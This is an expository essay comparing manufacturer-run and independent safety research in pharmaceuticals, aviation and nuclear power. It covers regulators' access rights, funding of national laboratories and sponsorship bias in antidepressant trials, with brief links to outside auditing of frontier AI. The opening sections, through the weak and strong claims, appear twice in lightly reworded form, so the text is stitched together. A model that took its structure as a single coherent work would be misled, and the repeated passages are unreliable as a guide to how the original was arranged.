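# Manufacturer-run and independent safety research in pharmaceuticals, nuclear power and aviation, and what it implies for AI

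## Who does safety research, and what makes it independent

Safety research studies how a product can hurt people and how to prevent it. In medicine, aviation and nuclear power, the companies that make the product do much of this research themselves. Regulators, government laboratories, universities and jointly funded industry institutes do the rest, and the split differs considerably by industry. The maker of a drug or an aircraft usually knows it better than anyone else and already has the engineers and test equipment. But the maker also stands to lose money if the research finds a serious danger, which raises the question of whether someone else should do it.

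The current American arrangements developed piecemeal, often after people had died. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) traces the requirement that drugs be approved before sale to a sulfanilamide medicine that killed more than 100 people in 1937, and later demands for proof that a drug works to the thalidomide tragedy of 1957 to 1961. But manufacturers sometimes want outside scrutiny, at least when they need public trust to sell their products. Aviation industry leaders campaigned for the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed that aircraft would never reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards.

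In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a drug may be sold. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the safety of aircraft, their engines and their major components. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power until Congress broke it up in the mid-1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over as regulator and has overseen reactor safety since 1975.

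### Four activities under one name

People use "safety research" loosely for at least four activities, which a gas boiler can illustrate. A chemist who measures how fast carbon monoxide builds up in a closed kitchen is researching hazards, to learn what can go wrong with any boiler. A laboratory that runs a new model through a set list of tests before shops may sell it is testing for approval. An official who reads the results, asks for a missing one and visits the factory is checking on behalf of a regulator. An engineer who takes a boiler apart to find out why a family fell ill is investigating an accident.

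A company can do well at approval testing and badly at hazard research, or the reverse. Approval testing answers a question that is already written down, such as whether exhaust stays below a limit. Hazard research can find dangers that no limit covers yet, so it is harder to order, schedule and judge from outside.

Drugs are the clearest example of testing and checking being done by different people. According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, a company must test a drug in the laboratory, on animals and then in people, and send the evidence to the agency's drug centre before it can sell the drug. A team of physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists at the centre reviews the data. The centre does not test drugs itself, though it does limited research on standards of quality, safety and effectiveness. It generally expects two well-designed trials, so that approval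 does not depend on a single result that could be due to chance or bias. The second trial guards better against chance than against bias, since the same company usually designs both. The FDA acknowledges that its reviewers and the company may analyse the same data and reach different conclusions. When the agency approves a drug early based on an indirect measure of benefit, the company must also run the later trials meant to confirm that benefit.

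Aviation also has an accident investigator that is separate from both the manufacturers and the regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021) explains that the FAA issues a type certificate for a new design after a review of engineering data, inspections and tests, and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft that leaves the factory. Once aircraft are in service, airlines and repair stations must report serious failures and defects. If an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a government agency, investigates and sends its recommendations to the FAA, which decides on the remedy and can order every operator to inspect or replace a part.

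A precedent for one activity is a poor guide to another. Aircraft makers test their own aircraft, which is a precedent for letting a maker do the testing for approval. But it is very weak evidence about who should look for hazards that the tests leave out, and no evidence about who should lead the inquiry after a crash.

Different organizations can do different parts of a safety check. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine oversight regimes, nearly all American, to work out who should audit advanced AI. They divide any check into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In drug approval, the company collects most of the evidence and the FDA judges it, so the term "independent review" is accurate only for the judging.

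### Five parts of independence

"Independent" is also a loose word, because a manufacturer or an outsider can fill each of five roles in a study: paying for it, choosing its question, doing the work, holding the raw data, and deciding whether the results are published. *Eliminating Barriers to an Effective Program of Nuclear Safety Research*, a chapter of a 1986 National Academies report, treats who should fund the research, who should conduct it and who should set its agenda as separate matters. Control of data and publication matters too, because a scientist with a public grant and a free choice of question can still depend on a company for the measurements or for permission to publish them.

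People usually ask first who pays for the research, with some reason. Trials funded by a drug's maker tend to favour the drug, a pattern researchers call sponsorship bias. Stein and colleagues point to a related pressure on private auditors. When a company picks and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a motive to be lenient so that the company will pick it again.

The choice of research question is less visible and may matter as much. A company can leave a danger unstudied without falsifying anything. Congress addressed this for nuclear power by giving the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) its own research office. The office's director recommends the research that the NRC needs for licensing and regulation (OpenJurist, *42 USC 5845*), so the agency doesn't have to wait for a reactor company to decide to study a question.

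Outsiders are freer of the manufacturer's interests but often know less about the product. Stein and colleagues therefore treat independence, competence and access separately. In their scheme, a company's internal auditors know the specific product and have access to everything, but they also have private interests. Public bodies are subject to public scrutiny and can have legal powers to enter and inspect, but they move staff and money around less easily and tend to build expertise only where the public cares about the risk. These are idealised types drawn from the literature on auditing. Stein and colleagues warn that real auditors who look independent on paper often have conflicts of interest, for instance through consulting work.

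In a drug trial, the raw data are the records of each patient, as opposed to the averages in a journal article. The sponsor, the company or body that pays for the trial, usually controls these records. Under a federal rule that FindLaw reprints, it must let FDA officers see, copy and verify them, and the FDA's *Federal Regulations for Clinical Investigators* puts the same duty on the doctors who run the trials. In nuclear power, by contrast, the 1986 committee could not work out how much safety research the five American reactor vendors (the companies that design and sell reactors) were paying for, because the companies treated the data as proprietary. The National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development*, an appendix to the same report, gives the committee's best guess as "tens of millions of dollars". Without knowing even the amount of research, the committee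 had little hope of assessing the findings.

Who benefits from a result depends on whether it is published. An FDA reviewer may read every record of a trial but be legally required to keep much of it confidential. The agency can act on what it knows, while doctors and rival researchers have to rely on what the sponsor chooses to publish.

A small case from the same appendix was independent of the industry in who did the work but not in who paid for it. In the mid-1980s Portland General Electric, a power company, was paying for university researchers at Oregon State to study thermal hydraulics, which is how water and steam carry heat through a reactor. To judge the other three parts, one would have to read the contract to see whether the professors picked the question, kept the measurements and could publish without asking. In a company's own drug trial, by contrast, the company pays, chooses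 the question and runs the study, but an FDA inspector can go through the records.

Public funding does not guarantee independence either. In 1986 the NRC sent more than four-fifths of its research funds to national laboratories. Federal laboratories were due to receive about $94 million from the NRC that year and about $118 million from the Department of Energy, which was spending at least 70 per cent of its civilian nuclear research budget on developing advanced reactors. So the laboratories that checked reactor safety for the regulator were getting more money from a department that was developing new reactors. This does not prove that their research was biased, but a reader who saw only "national laboratory" on the cover of a study would not know about the connection.

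### The three industries in outline

The table gives the usual pattern for the research and testing behind an approval, and leaves out many exceptions.

| Industry | Main funder | Main performer | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | The company that wants to sell the drug | The company, with the doctors it engages to run trials | The FDA, mainly by reviewing the company's data |
| Aviation | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The FAA, partly through the manufacturer's own employees; the NTSB after accidents |
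| Nuclear power | Vendors and utilities for their own designs and plants; the NRC for research behind its decisions | Industry and its contractors; national laboratories for the NRC | The NRC, with its own research office |

Nuclear power differs from the other two industries because its regulator pays for a large body of research. The NRC planned to spend about $108 million on research in fiscal year 1986, all of it on the safety of existing reactors. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which American utilities fund together, spent about $65 million on nuclear research in 1985, about a third of it on safety. On these figures the NRC was probably the largest single sponsor of reactor safety research in the country, although the guess about the vendors' spending leaves some room for doubt. The NRC's research budget had shrunk since 1981, when it was $209 million.

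Those sums are forty years old, but the office still exists. The NRC's *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research* describes staff who maintain their own computer models of reactors, run independent analyses for licensing, and carry out confirmatory research, which a regulator commissions to check the safety claims of the firms it regulates. The NRC decides what to investigate but shares some of the work with partners, including EPRI, an institute funded by the industry.

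The aviation row also needs caution, because many of the people who make findings for the FAA are designees, manufacturers' employees to whom the agency has delegated the task. Stein and colleagues rank aviation among the industries where public bodies are most involved in developing, collecting and judging evidence. How involved public bodies appear depends considerably on whether designees count as public or private, and the ranking doesn't settle that.

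### A weak claim and a strong claim

People arguing about who should study a dangerous product tend to conflate the claim that its makers must do much of the safety research with the stronger claim that outsiders therefore need little access to the product, the data or the staff.

Manufacturers do much of the safety testing of their own products. The current federal rule *Inspection and tests*, in eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), requires an applicant for approval of an aircraft design to carry out all the inspections and tests needed to determine that the aircraft meets the requirements and that its parts match the drawings. Drug companies have a similar duty. The rules for reactors leave more open. One current rule, eCFR's *Design requirements*, calls for analysis, test programmes, prototypes, operating experience or some combination to demonstrate that each safety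 feature works, but does not specify who must run the tests. In practice the designer does a good deal of this work, because it has the drawings and needs the licence.

The strong claim depends mostly on the inference behind its "therefore". In both aviation and pharmaceuticals, the law accepts the weak claim but rejects the strong one, at least for regulators. The aviation rule that requires a manufacturer to do all the tests also requires it to let the FAA make any inspection, and any flight or ground test, that the agency needs. The FDA has a similar right to copy trial records. Defenders of the strong claim can fairly argue that outsiders know too little to add much, that each visit takes up engineers' time, and that secrets leak. They can also make the good point that regulators are unusual outsiders because they have a legal duty of secrecy, and that these rules give university researchers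 no access. "Outsiders" therefore needs dividing into kinds as much as "independent" does. It is also fair to ask how often regulators use these rights.

Across nine regimes, Stein and colleagues found public bodies more involved where information is sensitive and claims are costly to verify. People cite these same conditions as reasons to keep outsiders away, so the finding is some evidence against that argument. I would not rely on it heavily, because nine cases is a small sample and the study recorded who does the auditing without measuring whether it works.

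## Who does safety research, and what makes it independent

Safety research is the study of how a product can hurt people and how to prevent the harm. In medicine, aviation and nuclear power, the companies that make the product do a large part of this work themselves. Regulators, government laboratories, universities and jointly funded industry institutes do the rest, and the split varies considerably between industries. The maker of a drug or an aircraft usually knows it better than anyone else and already has the engineers and test equipment to study it. But the maker also stands to lose money if the research finds a serious danger, which is a reason to have someone else do it.

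The present American arrangements developed piecemeal, often after people had died. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) traces compulsory approval of drugs before sale to a 1937 disaster in which a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people, and the later requirement to prove that a drug works to the thalidomide tragedy of 1957 to 1961. Aviation is a partial exception, because industry leaders campaigned for the Air Commerce Act of 1926, believing that aircraft would never reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. Manufacturers sometimes want outside scrutiny, at least when they need public trust to sell their products.

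In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a drug may go on sale. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the safety of aircraft, their engines and their major components. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power until Congress broke it up in the mid-1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has overseen reactor safety since 1975.

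### Four activities under one name

People use "safety research" loosely for at least four activities, which gas boilers can illustrate. A chemist who measures how fast carbon monoxide builds up in a closed kitchen is researching hazards, to learn what can go wrong with any boiler. A laboratory that runs a new model through a set list of tests before shops may sell it is testing for approval. An official who reads the results, asks for a missing one and visits the factory is checking on behalf of a regulator. An engineer who takes a family's boiler apart after they fall ill is investigating an accident to find the cause.

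A company can do well at approval testing and badly at hazard research, or the reverse. Approval testing checks whether a product meets a requirement that has already been written down, such as a limit on exhaust emissions. Hazard research can find dangers that no limit covers yet, which makes the research harder to commission, schedule and judge from outside.

According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must first test it in the laboratory and on animals, then in people, and send the evidence to the agency's drug centre. A team of physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists at the centre reviews the data. The centre does not test drugs itself, apart from limited research on standards of quality, safety and effectiveness. It generally expects two well-designed trials, in case the result of the first is due to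 chance or bias. The second trial is a better guard against chance than against bias, since the same company usually designs both. The FDA acknowledges that its reviewers and the company may reach different conclusions from the same data. When the agency approves a drug early based on an indirect measure of benefit, the company must also run the later trials to confirm the benefit.

Aviation also has an accident investigator that is independent of both the manufacturer and the regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021) explains that the FAA issues a type certificate for a new design after a review of engineering data, inspections and tests, and a separate airworthiness certificate for each aircraft that leaves the factory. Once the aircraft are flying, airlines and repair stations must report serious failures and defects.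 If one crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a government agency, investigates and sends recommendations to the FAA, which decides on the remedy and can order every operator to inspect or replace a part.

A precedent for one kind of safety work is often a poor guide to another. Aircraft makers test their own aircraft, which suggests that a maker can do the testing for approval. But this has little bearing on who should look for hazards that the tests leave out, and none on who should lead the inquiry after a crash.

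In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine oversight regimes, nearly all American, to work out who should audit advanced AI. They divide any check into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In drug approval, the company collects most of the evidence and the FDA judges it, so the term "independent review" is accurate only for the judging.

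### Five parts of independence

"Independent" is a similarly loose word. Either the manufacturer or an outsider can fund a study, choose its question, do the work, hold the raw data, or decide whether the results are published. *Eliminating Barriers to an Effective Program of Nuclear Safety Research*, a chapter of a 1986 National Academies report, treats who should fund the research, who should conduct it and who should set its agenda as separate matters. Control of data and publication also matters, because a scientist with a public grant and a free choice of question can still depend on a company for the measurements or for permission to publish them.

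Trials that a drug's maker pays for tend to favour the drug, a pattern researchers call sponsorship bias. Stein and colleagues point to a related pressure on private auditors, who have a motive to be lenient when the company they audit chooses and pays them, because they want the company to hire them again.

The choice of research question is less visible and may matter as much. A company can leave a danger unstudied without falsifying anything. Congress addressed this problem in nuclear power by giving the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), its own research office. Under *42 USC 5845* (OpenJurist), the office's director recommends the research the NRC needs for licensing and regulation, so the agency doesn't have to wait for a reactor company to study a question first.

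Outsiders are freer of the maker's interests but often know less about the product. Stein and colleagues therefore treat independence, competence and access separately. In their scheme, a company's internal auditors know the specific product and have access to everything, but they also have private interests. Public bodies are subject to public scrutiny and can have legal powers to enter and inspect, but they move staff and money around less easily and tend to build expertise only where the public cares about the risk. These are idealised types from the auditing literature, and real auditors who look independent on paper often have conflicts of interest, for instance through consulting work.

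For a drug trial, raw data means each patient's record, as opposed to the averages in a journal article. The sponsor, the company or body that pays for the trial, usually controls these records, but a federal rule reprinted by FindLaw requires it to let FDA officers see, copy and verify them. The doctors who run the trials have the same duty under the FDA's *Federal Regulations for Clinical Investigators*. Outsiders without such powers can have much less access. The 1986 committee could not work out how much the five American reactor vendors (the companies that design and sell reactors) were spending on safety research, because the companies treated the data as proprietary. The National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development*, an appendix to the same report, gives the committee's best guess as "tens of millions of dollars". Without knowing even the size of the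 research, the committee had little hope of assessing the findings.

Control over publication matters because a result can only help people who know about it. An FDA reviewer may read every record of a trial but be legally required to keep much of it confidential. The agency can act on those records, while doctors and rival researchers have to rely on what the sponsor chooses to publish.

The same appendix includes a small case that was independent in one part but not in another. In the mid-1980s Portland General Electric, a power company, was paying for research at Oregon State University on thermal hydraulics, the study of how water and steam carry heat through a reactor. The study was independent of the industry in who did the work, but not in who paid for it. To judge the other three parts, one would have to read the contract to see whether the professors picked the question, kept the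 measurements and could publish without asking. A company's own drug trial is close to the reverse. The company pays, chooses the question and runs the study, but an FDA inspector can go through the records.

Public funding does not guarantee independence either. The NRC planned to send more than four-fifths of its research funds to national laboratories in 1986. By the National Academies' figures, federal laboratories were due to receive about $94 million from the NRC that year and about $118 million from the Department of Energy, which was spending at least 70 per cent of its civilian nuclear research budget on developing advanced reactors. So the laboratories that checked reactor safety for the regulator were due to receive more money from a department whose civilian nuclear research was mainly aimed at new reactors. This does not prove bias, but a reader who saw only "national laboratory"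 on the cover of a study would not know about the other funding.

### The three industries in outline

The table gives the usual pattern for the research and testing behind an approval, and leaves out many exceptions.

| Industry | Main funder | Main performer | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | The company that wants to sell the drug | The company, with the doctors it engages to run trials | The FDA, mainly by reviewing the company's data |
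| Aviation | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The FAA, partly through the manufacturer's own employees; the NTSB after accidents |
| Nuclear power | Vendors and utilities for their own designs and plants; the NRC for research behind its decisions | Industry and its contractors; national laboratories for the NRC | The NRC, with its own research office |

In nuclear power, unlike pharmaceuticals and aviation, the regulator pays for a large body of research. The NRC planned to spend about $108 million on research in fiscal year 1986, down from $209 million in 1981. All of the 1986 money was for the safety of existing reactors. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which American utilities fund jointly, spent about $65 million on nuclear research in 1985, only about a third of it on safety. The NRC was therefore probably the largest single sponsor of reactor safety research in the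 country, although this is uncertain because the vendors' spending is a guess.

Those sums are forty years old, but the office still exists. According to the NRC's *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research*, its staff maintain their own computer models of reactors, run independent analyses for licensing, and carry out confirmatory research, which a regulator commissions to check the safety claims of the firms it regulates. The office does some of this work with partners, including EPRI, an institute funded by the industry, but the NRC still decides which questions to study.

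Stein and colleagues rank aviation among the industries where public bodies are most involved in developing, collecting and judging evidence. But some of the people who make findings for the FAA are designees, manufacturers' employees to whom the agency has delegated the task. If they are counted as the manufacturers' people, aviation looks much less public than its row suggests.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

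People arguing about who should study a dangerous product tend to conflate two claims. The weaker one is that its makers must do much of the safety research, and the stronger one is that outsiders therefore need little access to the product, the data or the staff.

It is hard to dispute that manufacturers do much of the safety testing on their own products. The eCFR is the US government's online edition of its federal regulations. One current rule in it, *Inspection and tests*, requires an applicant for approval of an aircraft design to make all the inspections and tests necessary to determine that the aircraft meets the requirements and that the parts match the drawings. Drug companies have a similar duty. For reactors, one current rule, the eCFR's *Design requirements*, is less explicit. It requires analysis, test programmes, prototypes, operating experience or some combination to demonstrate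 that each required safety feature works, but it does not specify who must run the tests. In practice the designer does a good deal of this work, because it has the drawings and needs the licence.

Most of the dispute is about whether the strong claim's conclusion follows from its premise. Its defenders can fairly argue that outsiders know too little to add much, that each visit takes up engineers' time, and that secrets leak. But the aviation rule that requires a manufacturer to do all the tests also requires it to let the FAA make any inspection, and any flight or ground test, that the agency needs. The FDA has a similar right to copy trial records. American law on drugs and aircraft is therefore consistent with the weak claim and contrary to the strong one, at least where the outsider is the regulator. A defender could reply that a regulator with a legal duty of secrecy is a special sort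 of outsider, and that these rules give university researchers no access. That is a good reply, so the case for access has to be made separately for each kind of outsider. It is also fair to ask how often regulators use these rights.

Stein and colleagues compared nine regimes and found public bodies more involved in auditing where information is sensitive and claims are costly to verify. This is some evidence against citing those conditions as reasons to keep outsiders away. Nine cases is a small sample, though, and the study compared who does the auditing without directly measuring whether it works.

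AI raises the same question because the companies that train the most capable models mostly do not release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so outsiders can use these models only through an interface. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, roughly the arrangement that someone who accepts the strong claim would choose.

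## Antidepressant trials: what changes when the maker pays

The effect of manufacturer funding on research is easiest to measure in medicine, because companies, universities and governments have sometimes run trials of the same product. Antidepressant trials have had especially close scrutiny. Many competing drugs treat the same illness, and psychiatrists score patients on a few standard scales, so trial results are fairly easy to compare.

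### What the FDA sees and what doctors read

The maker of a new antidepressant designs and pays for the drug's trials, and sends the FDA its plan for each one before it begins. The economist Oostrom (2024) explains in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* that the agency recommends three to five controlled trials, with comparisons against both a placebo and an existing treatment. A psychiatrist or psychologist usually rates each patient on the Hamilton scale for depression, and a patient counts as having responded if the score falls by at least half.

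When the trials end, the company must report all the results to the FDA, including those of failed trials. The FDA's reviewers already have the trial plans and can redo the analysis from the patients' records, so a company can't easily hide a failed trial from them or replace the outcome it promised to measure with one that came out better.

Doctors mostly rely on journals for trial results, and for decades a company could leave a failed trial unpublished with little risk that anyone would notice. Favourable results are published more often than unfavourable ones, which researchers call publication bias. As a result, the literature as a whole makes the drugs look better than they are, even if every paper is accurate.

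In 2008, Turner's group published a comparison of the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about the same 74 trials, which involved 12,564 patients. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) restates the results. The FDA had judged about half of the trials positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat the placebo on the main outcome, and nearly all of those appeared in journals as successes. Of the 37 others, only 4 appeared in a form that agreed with the FDA's judgment. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reuses the same data, 23 trials had no published results, so at least ten of the unsuccessful trials must have looked better in print than they were.

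Every trial of fluoxetine (Prozac) had published results, but 60 per cent of the sertraline (Zoloft) trials and 67 per cent of the bupropion (Wellbutrin) trials did not.

Turner's group then calculated an effect size for each set of documents by dividing the difference between drug and placebo by the spread of patients' scores. It was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, so a doctor who read every published paper would have overestimated the drugs' benefit by about a third. An effect size of 0.31 is still a benefit, though Ioannidis (2008), in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, asked whether the drugs' effectiveness was an "evidence myth". Ten years later *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs*, an analysis of 522 trials that included unpublished ones, found that all 21 drugs worked better than placebo, mostly by modest margins.

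### The same drugs under different sponsors

Turner's group compared companies' trials with the companies' published accounts of them, which does not show how trials with other funders would have turned out. Lundh and colleagues compared studies by funder in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers that had each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies. The industry-sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 34 per cent more likely to reach favourable conclusions. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

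The evidence on harms was inconclusive. Only four papers addressed the question, and their combined estimate was compatible with industry studies reporting favourable harms results anywhere from a third less often than other studies to nearly three times as often. Some harms also come to light only after approval, as the heart risks of Vioxx and Avandia did.

Simply counting successes by funder does not separate three possible causes of a difference in success rates. A company may have an unusually good drug and pay for ten trials of it while universities test older, weaker ones. Its trials will then succeed more often although nobody has done anything wrong. The company may instead test its drug only against weak competitors, so its trials look better because of the sponsor's choice. The third possible cause is outright distortion of results.

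Oostrom got round this by comparing trials that tested the same drugs but had different funders. For example, she compared 17 trials of Effexor, made by Wyeth, against Prozac, made by its rival Eli Lilly. Wyeth alone paid for 14 of them, and Effexor did better in 12 of those. Effexor did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. All 17 were randomised and double-blind, so neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which drug.

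This example is vivid but weak by itself, because three trials is a tiny comparison group. If funding made no difference, chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided in Wyeth's favour about one time in eight. Oostrom therefore collected every such pair she could find, from two large reviews of antidepressant and antipsychotic trials. Her main sample has 509 published trials with 1,215 arms, an arm being a group of patients who receive the same treatment. She estimated this equation:

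y(i,j) = α + β·Sponsor(i,j) + γ·X(i,j) + G(d,p) + ε(i,j)

Here y is the reported efficacy of arm i in trial j, usually measured relative to the placebo arm or, if there is none, to the least effective arm. Sponsor equals 1 if the drug's maker or marketer was financially involved in the trial and 0 if not. X covers the rating scale and the year of publication, and ε is the error term. The important term, G, is a separate constant for each drug d within each pair of drugs p. It accounts for anything that makes Effexor better or worse than Prozac in general, so β reflects only the difference between sponsored and unsponsored tests of the same drug against the same comparison drug.

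In placebo-controlled trials of paroxetine (Paxil) that its maker sponsored, 47 per cent of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31 per cent on placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25 and 23 per cent, an advantage of 2 points. The estimated effect of sponsorship on paroxetine's advantage over placebo is therefore 14 points.

Across all the pairs, the sponsorship effect β was 0.17 standard deviations, about 49 per cent of the average advantage of an arm over its comparison (0.35). The standard deviation here measures the spread between trial arms, so the 0.17 is not on the same scale as the effect sizes from Turner's group. A sponsored drug was also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant advantage, on a base of 24 per cent, and 28 points more likely to be the most effective drug in its trial, on a base of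 39 per cent.

The gap was widest between rival companies. It was 83 per cent of the average advantage when Oostrom compared industry-funded trials only with one another, and 39 per cent when she compared them with unsponsored trials. This fits a financial explanation, because each company wants its rival's drug to lose, while a university has less reason to favour either drug.

Timing may account for part of her estimate. Sponsored trials took place about four years earlier than unsponsored trials of the same pair, and a drug's early results may overstate its benefit because the FDA approves only drugs that did well, some of them by luck. The estimate fell to 0.14 when she allowed for the time since approval and to 0.10 when she gave more weight to larger trials, and both remained statistically significant. For antipsychotics alone it was 0.09, which she could not distinguish from zero.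 The method cannot be used for the newest drugs, for which doctors depend most on the maker's own evidence, because no pair of drugs without generic competitors had trials under different sponsors.

### How a sponsor can get a better result

A company can favour its own drug by testing it against a weak competitor, even in an impeccably run trial. Oostrom found that companies did test their drugs against worse competitors, and that they also funded trials of more effective drugs to begin with. Her 49 per cent excludes both effects because it compares like with like, but the raw gap between company trials and others includes them. In *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on what a trial's plan should contain, Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues (2025) now ask researchers to explain why they chose the comparator.

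A sponsor can also make a competitor look weak by testing it at too low a dose, or make a mild remedy look useless by testing it in severely ill patients. Oostrom recounts a dispute over St John's wort, a herbal supplement that a 1996 review without industry sponsorship judged better than placebo for mild to moderate depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial whose researchers concluded that the herb did not work for major depression. They argued that the earlier studies had used inadequate doses of standard antidepressants. Critics countered that the patients in Pfizer's trial were too seriously depressed for the herb to help.

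In Oostrom's sample, though, sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair of drugs were similar in dose, length, number of patients and severity of illness. She estimated that the features she could observe explained about 4 per cent of the sponsorship effect, but the interval runs from minus 38 to plus 45 per cent, so trial design could still matter a good deal. She also had no data on features such as how closely staff monitored the patients. She suggests that design may matter less in psychiatry than in other fields, because it is hard to predict which patients and conditions will favour a particular drug.

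In outcome switching, researchers see the results and then report a different measure or analysis from the one they had promised. Turner and colleagues describe two failed trials of desvenlafaxine (Pristiq), a newer antidepressant. The company's analysis for the FDA filled in missing scores for patients who dropped out by carrying their last score forward. The journal article merged the two trials and handled the dropouts with a different statistical model, and the combined result became significant. When Turner's group pooled the results as the FDA had reported them, the effect was only 0.10 and could easily have been due to chance. The article also reported the separate, non-significant results, but they began on the fifth page of its results section.

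The choice of what to measure can help a sponsor even if it never switches outcomes. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials*, which covers trials from 2013 to 2015, reports that when researchers measured clinical outcomes, the odds ratio for a favourable outcome was 1.50 in for-profit trials and 1.27 in others. For surrogate outcomes, such as a laboratory value that stands in for a patient's health, it was 3.72 against about 1.6. Companies may pick surrogates because they make a drug look better or because they are quicker to measure, and it is hard to tell how much each reason matters. Cochrane's reviewers found no difference between industry and other studies in the risk of selective outcome reporting, so selective reporting may be as common in universities.

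Leaving trials unpublished is probably the most important mechanism behind the sponsorship effect for these drugs. In Oostrom's data, 85 per cent of both sponsored and unsponsored arms were published. But the better a sponsored drug performed, the more likely its trial was to be published, while performance made little difference for unsponsored drugs. When she added the 77 unpublished trials whose results she could obtain, the sponsorship effect shrank by 20 per cent.

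Many other trials had left no results. Of 163 comparable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23 per cent had results in her sample, which suggested that about four trials took place for every one she could see. If that ratio held for the unpublished trials, the sponsorship effect would fall by about half, and if it held for the whole sample, by about 90 per cent. The 90 per cent figure is fragile because she had to count each known unpublished trial 19 times, assuming that the trials nobody can see resemble the ones that were eventually found. She calls the exercise back-of-the-envelope, and its standard errors are large.

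Spin means describing results more favourably than the numbers justify, without changing the numbers. Cochrane's reviewers found that results and conclusions agreed 17 per cent less often in industry studies than in others. In *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry*, Ornelas, Pazini and colleagues (2024) found that only 11 of 82 company-backed trials of antibody drugs acknowledged any uncertainty in the estimates in their conclusions. Where the sponsor held the data and the right to publish, 26 per cent of the papers addressed the need for further studies, compared with 68 per cent where it did not.

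### What changed after registration

A public register makes it harder to hide a trial, because outsiders can see that it was started. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would publish only trials registered in advance. The rule applied to trials starting from July 2005. A 2007 law required companies and other researchers to post the results of many trials.

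Oostrom estimated a sponsorship effect of 0.22 standard deviations for trials published up to 2005 and 0.07 for later ones. Registered trials showed roughly no sponsorship effect, but they made up only 12 per cent of her sample, and their difference from unregistered trials was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

In a 2022 study, Turner and colleagues repeated their comparison of FDA files with journal articles, this time for four antidepressants that the agency approved between 2008 and 2013. The newer trials were larger, with a median of about 440 patients, compared with about 148 in the older ones.

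| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Unsuccessful trials that journals reported accurately | 4 of 37 | 7 of 15 |
| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Inflation | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Most of the improvement came from two drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, whose makers published every trial accurately. For vilazodone (Viibryd), by contrast, both successful trials appeared in journals but none of the five unsuccessful ones did. Its effect size was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's files. When Turner's group counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the inflation across the four drugs vanished. This result may deserve less weight, they suggest, because the FDA approves doses partly by how well they did, so the narrower analysis leaves out many of the failures.

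The 30 trials give some support to registration. All 22 with a registry number were published in some form, while six of the eight without one never reached a journal. But the 22 include the two desvenlafaxine trials in the misleading combined article, so registration did not guarantee an honest account.

It is uncertain how much credit the rules deserve. Lawsuits over antidepressants and embarrassment after the 2008 study were pushing companies in the same direction, and both research teams acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes. Enforcement has also been lax. Oostrom cites estimates that fewer than half of the trials covered by the 2007 law comply with it, and Turner's group put the uncollected fines at more than $5 billion. Turner's group would prefer journals to decide whether to accept a paper before the trial starts, based on its question and method. More than 300 journals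 in various fields offer this, but few major medical journals do. Most of the antidepressants and antipsychotics on sale were approved before any of these reforms, and much of the evidence for them still dates from that time.

### Where the gap is small or missing

*Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Guimarães, Santos and colleagues, 2026) examined 178 trials in hand surgery and found no significant association between funding and favourable results. But only 32 of the trials were industry-funded, too few to tell an effect of the size Cochrane found from chance. The main outcome was favourable in 47 per cent of industry-funded trials and 36 per cent of the rest, and the conclusions were favourable in 66 and 49 per cent. Those ratios, 1.29 and 1.35, are almost the same as Cochrane's 1.27 and 1.34.

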